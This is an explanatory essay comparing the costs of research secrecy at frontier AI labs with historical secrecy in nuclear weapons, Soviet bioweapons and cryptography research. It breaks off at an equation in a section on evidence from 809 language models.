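# The cost of secrecy in frontier AI research compared with nuclear, biological and cryptographic research

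## What does it cost to keep research secret, and who pays?

Research secrecy means withholding scientific or technical results from people who could use them. In the twentieth century, governments did this on a large scale in work on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cryptography (the science of codes and ciphers). The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier labs, now do it too. They include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. These labs sell access to their models and publish some of their research, but they keep secret many of the methods that make the models good.

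When a company, laboratory or agency keeps a research result secret, its rivals lose the chance to learn from it. The organization usually loses something too, because research depends on criticism, borrowed ideas and staff who talk to one another. How much it loses depends on how the research works and how strictly the organization guards the result.

### How a frontier lab makes progress

A current AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. A number sets the strength of each connection between units. During training, the model works through a huge set of examples, and a program adjusts these numbers whenever the model makes a mistake. The finished numbers are the model weights, which a lab can store as a file.

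Progress in AI comes from computing power (compute), data and algorithms. A lab can buy chips and, up to a point, data, but it has to invent or copy algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Staff first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some rewards are based on people's preferences and others on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Finally, engineers connect the model to tools and filters and release it as a product.

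Labs track pretraining with a measure called loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says loss measures how well a raw model compresses the information in text, which amounts to how well it predicts the next piece. A lower loss is better, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Better algorithms let a lab reach the same performance with less compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, reports that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Training compute for frontier models was also growing about fivefold a year, so effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better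 methods, rose more than tenfold annually.

Labs find better methods mostly by trying things. They run experiments at several scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which the final training runs behind its released models took 9.6%. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed comparable figures when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments.

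The sums have since grown. Anthropic's IPO filing shows a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers. Experiment compute is the part of such a bill that pays for trying ideas, rather than for training the final model or serving users.

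Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is of no use without researchers to propose experiments worth running. In one of the models Tadepalli uses, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute raised to the power 0.45. The exponents are assumptions, but the form is useful for thinking about secrecy, which can waste either labour or compute.

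### What a lab has to hide

Model weights are the most obvious secret, because a thief who copies them can run the model at once. Labs also withhold their training data, how they divide their compute, and figures that show their progress. Those figures included pretraining loss until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record. He conceded that it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

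Most of what follows concerns another kind of secret, the algorithmic insight, which is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes an AI system better or cheaper to build or run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which they apply. Some apply to training, such as a new network design or a better way to select data. Others improve a model after pretraining, and a third group makes a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. Public examples show how large these secrets can be. A specialist can explain the mechanism behind the transformer, the network design used in almost all current language models, in a conversation, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

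An insight is harder to protect than a file of model weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, but a single training recipe may exist in code on a developer's machine, an internal document, a message thread and several people's memories. Part of it may be tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Engineers have to know a technique to apply it, so useful insights tend to spread inside the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

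Stolen weights let a thief use one model, while a stolen insight can help with every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Some insights are also visible in the product. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons through a problem before answering, rivals know that this is possible, though a subtle training trick may leave no trace.

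### Three degrees of secrecy

People call a laboratory "secret" whether it only declines to publish its research or operates behind a fence in a desert. These two kinds of secrecy have such different costs that they need separate terms.

The mildest degree of secrecy is non-publication, in which a lab keeps a result out of papers, talks and product documents while its own staff discuss it freely. For example, Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Their agreement let Anthropic redact what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could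 accelerate other AI developers". When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the full text either.

A stricter lab also restricts information internally by dividing itself into compartments. Each compartment is a group of people and systems cleared for one body of information, and colleagues outside it have little more access to that information than strangers do. The division can be informal, with a team keeping a sensitive project to itself, or it can involve lists of authorised people, code names, separate non-disclosure agreements and software that blocks files from leaving the compartment.

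The strictest secrecy requires isolated facilities, where computers have no connection to outside networks. Researchers may work only in approved buildings and undergo background checks like those for government secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade protections in five levels by the strength of the attacker, and their top level includes travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site. They expect such facilities to take years to build, perhaps with a government's help.

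Each degree of secrecy normally includes the restrictions of the milder ones, and a lab can apply different degrees to different results. It might publish its safety research, share an efficiency trick with all its engineers, and restrict a new training method to twenty people. The cost of secrecy at a lab is therefore the total cost of many separate decisions.

### The secret-holder's costs

Direct spending on security is the easiest cost to see because guards, monitoring software, vetting, separate computers and special buildings appear in a budget. Withholding results from publication requires little of this spending, but isolated facilities require a great deal, and work on them has to start long before the protection is in place.

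Secrecy slows collaboration, though this does not appear in any budget. A researcher may wait for permission to consult a colleague, or never learn that the colleague has met the same problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strong protection to constrain collaboration and slow development. They see a particular difficulty for AI, because researchers often have to combine insights from several areas, which strict compartments forbid. This is expert judgement from a workshop and follow-up interviews with twenty specialists, and the study did not measure any lab's output. The specialists who pressed for strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive, but disagreed with the others about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

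The same barriers also lead to duplicated work. Two teams that cannot see each other's results may run the same failed experiment, and in AI the repeat wastes compute as well as salaries. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress would slow by about 6% if compartments wasted a tenth of researchers' effort and no compute, and by 10% if they also wasted a tenth of the compute. These fractions are hypothetical, and the actual waste would have to be measured.

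A lab that keeps its research secret takes in fewer ideas and people. Outsiders cannot improve a method they have never seen, and scientists who want a public record of their work may take jobs elsewhere. The effect is limited, because a lab that publishes nothing can still read everything others publish. It misses only the ideas that others would share in return for its own, as when researchers trade hints at a conference. The loss curves are a small example of such a trade. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve within two weeks of OpenAI's and said that he was "responding in kind". OpenAI thus learned something about a competitor by disclosing something about itself, though a rival can learn from a loss curve where a lab stands and very little about how it got there.

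Errors may also survive because no outsider catches them. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and the company's researchers were unsure which was right. Wider publication would have let more critics examine that evidence. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

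Secrecy also harms society, for example by weakening oversight and slowing science elsewhere. The secret-holder counts these harms only when they affect it in turn, as when a legislature distrusts it after requesting a document and not receiving it.

### Isolation loss and exclusion loss

The main benefit of secrecy is a longer lead. An insight gives an advantage only until rivals find it, copy it or make it obsolete, and secrecy is an attempt to extend that time. How much this is worth depends on how much a rival would save by knowing the insight. Denain and Wu reason that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

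A spillover is knowledge that passes from one organisation to another without payment, and withholding publication prevents only some spillovers. Rumours still spread, and employees still move between companies. Competitors can also study a model's behaviour or train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. If followers save on exploration, final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute than they take at a leading lab. Denain and Wu found that this was true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai. They drew no firm conclusion because they had only three companies to compare and the margins of error were wide.

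Isolation loss is the harm secrecy does to the secret-holder through slower work, missed ideas, lost staff and undetected errors. It can arise at any of the three degrees, even in a lab with no fence. Exclusion loss is what rivals lose because they cannot see the secret-holder's results. Both are measured against what would have happened if the secret-holder had been open, so nobody can observe either directly. Security spending is a separate cost, measured in money.

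Exclusion loss depends on the rival. A company without enough chips to use a training method loses little by not knowing it, and one that would have found the method on its own a month later is delayed by a month. When labs keep secrets from one another, each bears its own isolation loss and the exclusion loss the others impose. A secret-holder that cares only about its lead benefits from secrecy if its rivals slow down more than it does, but one that wants a result soon, no matter who else has it, must count its isolation loss even if its lead grows.

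Several features of AI research could make isolation loss and exclusion loss larger or smaller than they were in nuclear, biological and cryptographic research: its need for computing power, how quickly its methods go out of date, its reliance on experiment, its dependence on academic talent and shared software, the size of its teams, and the growing use of AI systems as researchers. A fair comparison has to hold the degree of secrecy constant. A company that does not publish and a weapons laboratory with armed guards differ in their rules as well as in their science, and either could explain a difference in their losses.

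## What did secrecy cost nuclear, biological and cryptographic research?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, passed through all three degrees of secrecy in about three years. In 1939 refugee physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that gives the bomb its energy, and by mid-1940 most American researchers in the field had agreed. In June 1940 a government research committee took over the uranium work and divided it into compartments. The Army took charge in 1942 and put the most sensitive laboratories behind fences. Many researchers therefore worked on the same problem under several sets of rules, and some later described how the rules had hindered their work.

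### Groves's compartments

President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the project in March 1942 and asked for "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, relied above all on compartmentalisation. He wanted each person to know everything their job required and nothing else.

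The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, describes how widely Groves applied this rule. Staff worked in small teams that could not discuss their tasks with one another. Officers divided factory blueprints so that no single reader could tell what a plant was for, and managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one uranium plant, workers received a plausible but false account of what they were making.

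Compartmentalization probably hindered most of the workforce very little. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Most of them built or ran factories, and an operator can watch a dial without knowing the physics behind it. Groves thought compartmentalization improved efficiency by keeping people at their own work. Goldberg (1995) notes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves considered the scientists' contribution crucial but only one of many parts of the project. The complaints about compartmentalization come mostly from the scientists, so they describe the part of the project where secrecy did the most harm.

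The scientists objected to rules like the ones Groves agreed on in June 1943 with Arthur Compton, who directed the reactor research in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The agreement listed which subjects the two laboratories could discuss and who could discuss them. It excluded production reactors, weapons and the timetable of the work. To discuss the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or an approved group leader had to travel to Chicago. Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules might be too strict, and Oppenheimer soon found the contact between sites inadequate.

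The Manhattan Project also lost at least one senior physicist because of compartmentalization. Edward Condon came to Los Alamos from the Westinghouse Research Laboratories and decided within a month that he would be more useful back at Westinghouse. He compared working under the policy to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back".

Even people who accepted the policy thought it hindered research. James Franck, a physicist on the project, said in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be unrelenting, but that secrecy had wasted talent, labour and time. Groves conceded something similar to a Senate committee in 1946, in remarks quoted in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of a guide for American officials who decide what to classify. He agreed that scientists do better work when they know more about related fields, but said military security had to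 come first even if it sometimes made their research worse. Leo Szilard tried to estimate how much secrecy had harmed the work, which neither Franck nor Groves did.

### Szilard's eighteen months

Szilard, a physicist, was among the first to see that fission might make a bomb possible. After the war he told a congressional committee that compartmentalizing information had delayed the project: "We could have had it eighteen months earlier."

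Szilard's charge concerns uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb but is very hard to separate from the common form. In 1940 and 1941 he and Enrico Fermi were studying chain reactions at Columbia University, while the chemist Harold Urey worked on separating uranium-235. According to Szilard's reminiscences, Urey had orders not to discuss with the two physicists whether anyone could prepare it in quantity. Szilard believed that as a result no physicist could tell the government that a practicable amount would be enough for a bomb. British scientists, who worked under looser rules, reached that conclusion first and told the Americans.

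These events took place before Groves arrived, so Szilard's criticism applies to the civilian committees of 1940 and 1941. The dates allow a rough test of his figure. The compartment rules began in June 1940. According to the encyclopedia article *S-1 Executive Committee*, the British MAUD committee finished its report on 15 July 1941 and judged that a uranium-235 bomb might be feasible in as little as two years. The delay was thirteen months if it ended with that report, and twenty if it lasted until February 1942, when a reorganisation moved the Columbia group to Chicago.

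The figure of eighteen months therefore fits the dates, but only if Urey, Fermi and Szilard would have found the answer almost at once and the government would have acted on it. Szilard's reminiscences make the second condition doubtful. He recalled that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. The government took months to deliver $6,000 for graphite. Fermi was not convinced that the matter was urgent, and for a time he studied cosmic rays instead. In June 1940 Lyman Briggs, chairman of the government's Uranium Committee, dissolved a technical group that included Szilard and Fermi. He feared a congressional investigation if the project failed after foreigners had recommended spending large sums on it. Szilard thought this stopped the work for another six months.

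A more cautious estimate would start in November 1940, when Columbia's new $40,000 contract put Szilard on the payroll, and end with the British report, giving a delay of about eight months. Some later events might also count as a cost of secrecy. Briggs locked the British papers in a safe, and his colleagues learned how urgent they were only when the physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain to press the case. It is hard to tell from this act alone whether Briggs was guarding a secret or had misjudged the papers.

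A delay of eight months would still have been serious. The first test took place in July 1945, and without the delay a bomb would have been ready in November 1944, while Germany was still fighting. But the United States did not enter the war until December 1941, and a government at peace might not have paid for the factories even if the physicists had explained the case clearly. Szilard's figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the delay this one barrier caused.

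### Openness inside the fence

Groves accepted an exception at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer argued that scientists there had to talk freely to one another, and conceded that this required tight controls on contact with the outside. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules Oppenheimer set in June 1943. Staff could see written material if it would make them more effective, and he did not regulate conversation, though he urged people to think before speaking. The laboratory also began a technical colloquium, soon held weekly, where researchers from different groups discussed the work.

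Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but exclude technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

In exchange for this freedom, the residents lived behind guards and two rings of fencing, censors read their letters, and until the autumn of 1944 they could leave the area only in an emergency. Some of the loss from isolation thus fell on the researchers' private lives instead of their research. Physical isolation partly replaced internal compartments, because a laboratory that nobody could easily leave could allow more discussion inside.

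Groves did not always put security first. He appointed Oppenheimer despite the physicist's past Communist associations and ordered his clearance in July 1943 over the doubts of security officers, because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Groves later said speed had been the overriding consideration in such decisions.

Two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed weapon designs to the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Los Alamos was an exception to compartmentalization, and free discussion there probably widened what each could learn. But compartments did not stop Soviet agents from obtaining information from the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago. American investigators discovered that spying during the war, but learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war ended.

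*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* convincingly attributes the Manhattan Project's quick success, despite so many barriers, to the fact that Groves's organisation had hired most of the world's leading specialists, including refugees from Germany, Austria and Italy and a British contingent. An organisation in that position loses much less by cutting itself off, because most of the people it would want to consult already work for it.

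### Four years to the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Several factors besides secrecy contributed to that delay, although it is often treated as a measure of how long the secret lasted.

The basic physics was never an American secret. In March and April 1939, research groups in three countries independently measured roughly how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. By the end of 1940 the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany, France, Britain and Japan had begun work on military uses of uranium. When well-known American names disappeared from the journals, Soviet physicists took it as a sign of a secret programme.

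Many of the documents leaked too. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific director, mentions about 3,000 pages of newly acquired espionage material. A physicist who joined the Soviet office for atomic espionage after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes, most of them from classified American reports.

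Even with these documents, the Soviet programme needed years. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs to build a bomb, including uranium-235 or plutonium, specialists, processing plants, institutions able to manage huge construction projects, and a test site. Espionage could save Soviet scientists from mistakes, but the programme still had to find the ore and build the plants.

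They also had to acquire skills that were not in the documents. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this tacit knowledge in weapons design and wrote about it in The Independent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had expected the hard part to be making the uranium and plutonium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

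Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which a weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but this is limited evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi, who thought experience mattered most in obtaining the material, manufacturing the parts and finding out whether the weapon worked. The physicists produced only a paper design and did not have to do any of these things.

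Tacit knowledge protects a secret-holder, because a rival who steals a document gets only part of the skill. It also makes internal barriers more damaging, because a written report sent from one compartment to another leaves out the part of the skill that people pass on by working together.

Withholding a single measurement may have delayed German nuclear research more than any of Groves's security measures. In spring 1940 Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which determines whether it can be used in a reactor. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. Fermi angrily called the idea absurd, but George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and they withheld it. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and stopped seriously considering graphite. According to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, the correct value would probably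 have made their research much more successful. American colleagues could still see the unpublished results, so the secrecy did almost no harm to American research.

### Secrecy after the war

Unlike wartime secrecy, peacetime secrecy had no end in sight. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, reported trouble hiring scientists who feared they would never be able to publish. A Defense Department study in 1970 found that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it increasingly hard to recruit the most able people. These complaints from employers include no count of the people who stayed away, but they are more credible because the employers had good reason to want secrecy to work.

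Direct spending on secrecy also grew, and in fiscal year 2000 American government agencies and their contractors spent about $5.2 billion on classification of all kinds. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* includes one estimate that information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project, though according to the same chapter, officials have measured the indirect costs poorly. By contrast, the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers, and a Defense Department panel later credited that decision with significantly increasing the American lead in both fields.

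Secrecy shielded the Manhattan Project from Congress as well as from enemies. Wellerstein writes that the project's leaders feared Congress because it could cut their funding or force a public debate, which German knowledge of the project could not do. Keeping Congress uninformed became harder as the budget rose. When officials expected to need at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, they had to brief congressional leaders, and in February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise his concerns publicly unless someone told him what the money was for. Scientists on the project also objected to secrecy. Teller, who spent much of his career designing weapons for the government, campaigned against scientific secrecy for the rest of his life.

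### A programme that had to hide its existence

Secrecy was harder to maintain in biological weapons research. In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, with much of the work done in institutes that appeared to be civilian. By most estimates the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Its managers had to hide this work from foreign governments, the public and often other Soviet scientists.

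*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) compares the Soviet bioweapons programme with the earlier American one, using interviews with people who had worked in both to describe daily practice that official records seldom cover. It argues that the greatest obstacle to making such weapons is access to specialised knowledge. If so, the best measure of a programme is how well it creates knowledge and passes it on. That depends on how managers organise the work and on the political and economic setting. Covert programmes find it especially hard to provide the right conditions, because the steps they take to avoid detection make it harder to share knowledge.

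The same mechanism operated at Los Alamos and Chicago, but a covert programme has fewer ways round it. Groves could recruit famous physicists by telling them, once they had clearance, what the work was for. A manager protecting a cover story has to be careful about whom to hire, which outsiders to consult and what one institute may tell another. In a chapter title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls the Soviet result "failed integration".

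*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a separate case study of a former Soviet production site in Kazakhstan, reached a compatible result. Much of the skill the site needed lay in the experience of the people who had worked there, and money, equipment and written instructions did not explain what it could do. A programme can pass instructions between compartments fairly easily, but passing on experience usually requires moving a person, and each move increases the number of people who know about the work.

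It is difficult to say how much of the Soviet failure was due to secrecy, because poor management can waste knowledge even without it. The American programme, which President Richard Nixon ended in 1969, did not have to hide a treaty violation, yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still describes its outcome as scientific progress and operational failure. Her earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), drew on both cases to argue that even a programme with the right information and experts can fail.

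Secrecy was also common throughout Soviet science. In the 1980s an American expert panel blamed it for duplicated work, the slow spread of new methods and errors that better review would have caught, in both civilian and military fields. The weapons programme may therefore have performed badly compared with open Western laboratories but only slightly worse than other Soviet research. The evidence that secrecy did harm is much stronger than the evidence of how much, and nobody has estimated the loss in months, as Szilard did for uranium.

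### Public-key cryptography

A few people can invent a cipher at their desks, without ore or a factory, so cryptography should be the easiest of the three fields to keep secret. Two cryptographic discoveries from the early 1970s had very different results for the organisations that hid them.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key in advance, often by sending a courier. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in internal papers that sharing a key in advance wasn't necessary. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson soon found practical methods.

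Williamson's method depends on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 3 and 7. Alice secretly chooses 2, works out 3² = 9, divides by 7 and sends Bob the remainder, 2. Bob secretly chooses 5, works out 3⁵ = 243, divides by 7 and sends Alice the remainder, 5. Alice raises the 5 she received to the power of her secret number and gets 25, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Bob raises the 2 he received to the power of his secret number and gets 32, which also leaves a remainder of 4. They now share the number 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper could find these secret numbers by trial and error, but with numbers hundreds of digits long an ordinary computer would take far too long.

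GCHQ told the public nothing. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea and the key-exchange method in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT followed in 1977 with the encryption method now called RSA. Cocks had anticipated it by about four years. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes Diffie and Hellman's ideas as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet.

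GCHQ disclosed in December 1997, less than a month after Ellis died, that it had invented public-key cryptography first. The online copy of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999) notes that the security researcher Ross Anderson questioned the claim. Diffie accepted that the inventions had been parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

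Recognition and patents went to the Americans, but GCHQ's greater loss was not seeing how useful its discovery could be. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British team did not see it as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, and did not think of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. He thinks these uses were obvious to anyone trying to protect business and private messages, but much less obvious to people securing a military. Ellis seems to have agreed. When Diffie asked him about the work, he replied, according to Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019), "you people made much more of it than we did".

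Doubt may have held GCHQ back as well. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that the agency hesitated to use the method because it was not sure the method was safe. Confidence in a cipher grows as capable people try to break it and fail. GCHQ had capable people, but they were few compared with the academics and companies who began testing the published methods after 1976.

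GCHQ itself lost less than the story suggests, because it could read the American papers as soon as they appeared and adopt anything it liked. It also broke other people's codes, which was harder once everyone had strong encryption, so it may have benefited from a few more years of silence. British companies, which might have built products on the idea, had more reason to regret the secrecy.

### Differential cryptanalysis

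The other discovery was a method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. A team at IBM found it while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, a cipher for banks and other businesses that the American government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, gives his account in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. In each round, eight look-up tables each turn six bits into four. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference through the rounds. Each round mixes the same key bits into both messages, so the key doesn't change the difference between the inputs to each table. If a table turns one input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict how the difference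 will change over many rounds, find the pairs that match the prediction and use them to work out the key.

The IBM team chose its tables to resist this kind of attack. Any given input difference can arise from 32 pairs of inputs, and the designers allowed at most eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later published an attack on the full cipher, it needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, too many to be useful in practice.

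IBM published the cipher in full but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, the company withheld them because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Schneier recalls in *The Legacy of DES* that the NSA had altered the algorithm and cut the key to less than half its length, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. IBM could not explain that the cipher's tables were unusually strong without revealing why. Coppersmith published the design criteria in 1994, partly to end the suspicion.

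That distrust was the main harm, but it did not stop DES from spreading, because companies had few alternatives. Secrecy barely hurt the research. IBM needed the discovery for a product it was already building, so its engineers used it immediately, whereas GCHQ had solved a problem that mattered more to other people. The IBM team was also small; Coppersmith names ten developers, including himself, and mentions several consultants.

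IBM's secrecy hurt outside cipher designers. The Japanese company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published a differential attack on a version of it. IBM's designers had known how to guard against such attacks for some sixteen years. Biham and Shamir had started their own work on the technique in 1988. Unlike GCHQ's rivals, they had a complete published cipher to practise on, IBM's DES, and outsiders could use it to rediscover the design reasons IBM had kept secret.

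### The three fields compared

The table lists the features that most affected these costs. The last row gives the time between the first secret success and the first equivalent by a rival or in public. This includes time that rivals spent building factories, learning skills or working on other problems, so it is an upper limit on the delay that secrecy caused. Biology has no figure because the Soviet programme had no known rival doing the same work after the United States ended its own programme.

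| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material bottleneck | Uranium-235 or plutonium, from very large plants | Smaller than in the nuclear case; expertise and organisation are the main obstacles | Almost none |
| People who had to know | About 130,000 employees, few of whom knew the purpose; several thousand staff at Los Alamos | Tens of thousands of employees in the Soviet programme, most with partial knowledge | Three inventors at GCHQ; ten named developers and some consultants at IBM |
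| Reliance on open science | High until 1940, then low, because the project hired most of the leading experts | Published biology was available, but cover stories restricted contact with outside experts | Low in the early 1970s, when little public research existed; higher once academics entered the field |
| Source of feedback | Physical measurements, working reactors and a test explosion | Laboratory work and trials, with results spread across separate institutes | Mathematical analysis and attempts to break the cipher, which improve with more critics |
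| Years until others caught up | Four, with the help of espionage | No comparable rival | Six for the public-key idea, about four for RSA, about sixteen for differential cryptanalysis |

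## Does the need for vast computing power make AI secrets cheaper to keep?

A spy who learned the RSA method could have used it the same day, while Soviet physicists with thousands of pages of stolen bomb documents still needed years to build the necessary plants. AI research resembles both cases, because a training method can leak in a conversation but is of little use without many chips. If rivals mainly lack chips, a lab can guard its methods lightly and lose little when one leaks. If a better method can substitute for chips, a leak helps companies that cannot buy more of them, and strict protection may be worthwhile.

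### Chips as a guard

A common yardstick for a frontier model is a training run of 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 H100s would need three months to complete the run.

Few organisations can pay for that, and the leading labs far outspend most of those that can. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. American export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry also hold back Chinese companies.

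A shortage of chips also makes it harder for a rival to find the method independently. With the exponents Greenblatt assumed, a rival with equal staff and a tenth of the compute would advance about 35% as fast. Any formula in which experiments need compute also implies slower progress for a rival with less of it.

This is the best case for saying that compute protects AI secrets as scarce uranium-235 once protected the bomb. But AI chips, unlike uranium-235 then, are commercial goods. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A company short of chips can rent them through the cloud or smuggle them, and a rich company or government may already have plenty. Compute therefore protects secrets mainly from poorer rivals.

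### When a method replaces chips

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software also lets a developer reach a higher level of capability with the compute it already has. A method that cuts the compute requirement to a quarter therefore helps a company as much as quadrupling its chips. A leading lab could buy more chips instead, but a company under export controls often cannot, so it should be willing to pay more for the method.

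The Chinese company DeepSeek shows what a developer in that position can do. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about two months on 2,000 chips. DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that OpenAI's comparable o1 took ten times as many.

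A leak cannot remove a compute gap. If a lab has ten times a rival's compute and methods three times as efficient, its effective compute is thirty times the rival's. If all its methods leak, the ratio falls to ten. The leak triples the effective compute of any rival that used the less efficient methods, however many chips it has. It matters most to a rival just short of some threshold, such as a model good enough to sell or to run cyberattacks. How much a lab should spend to prevent the leak depends on whether more of its lead comes from compute or from methods.

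### Evidence from 809 models

MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure the two parts in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected training compute figures for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Most of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

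They fitted this equation to the data:

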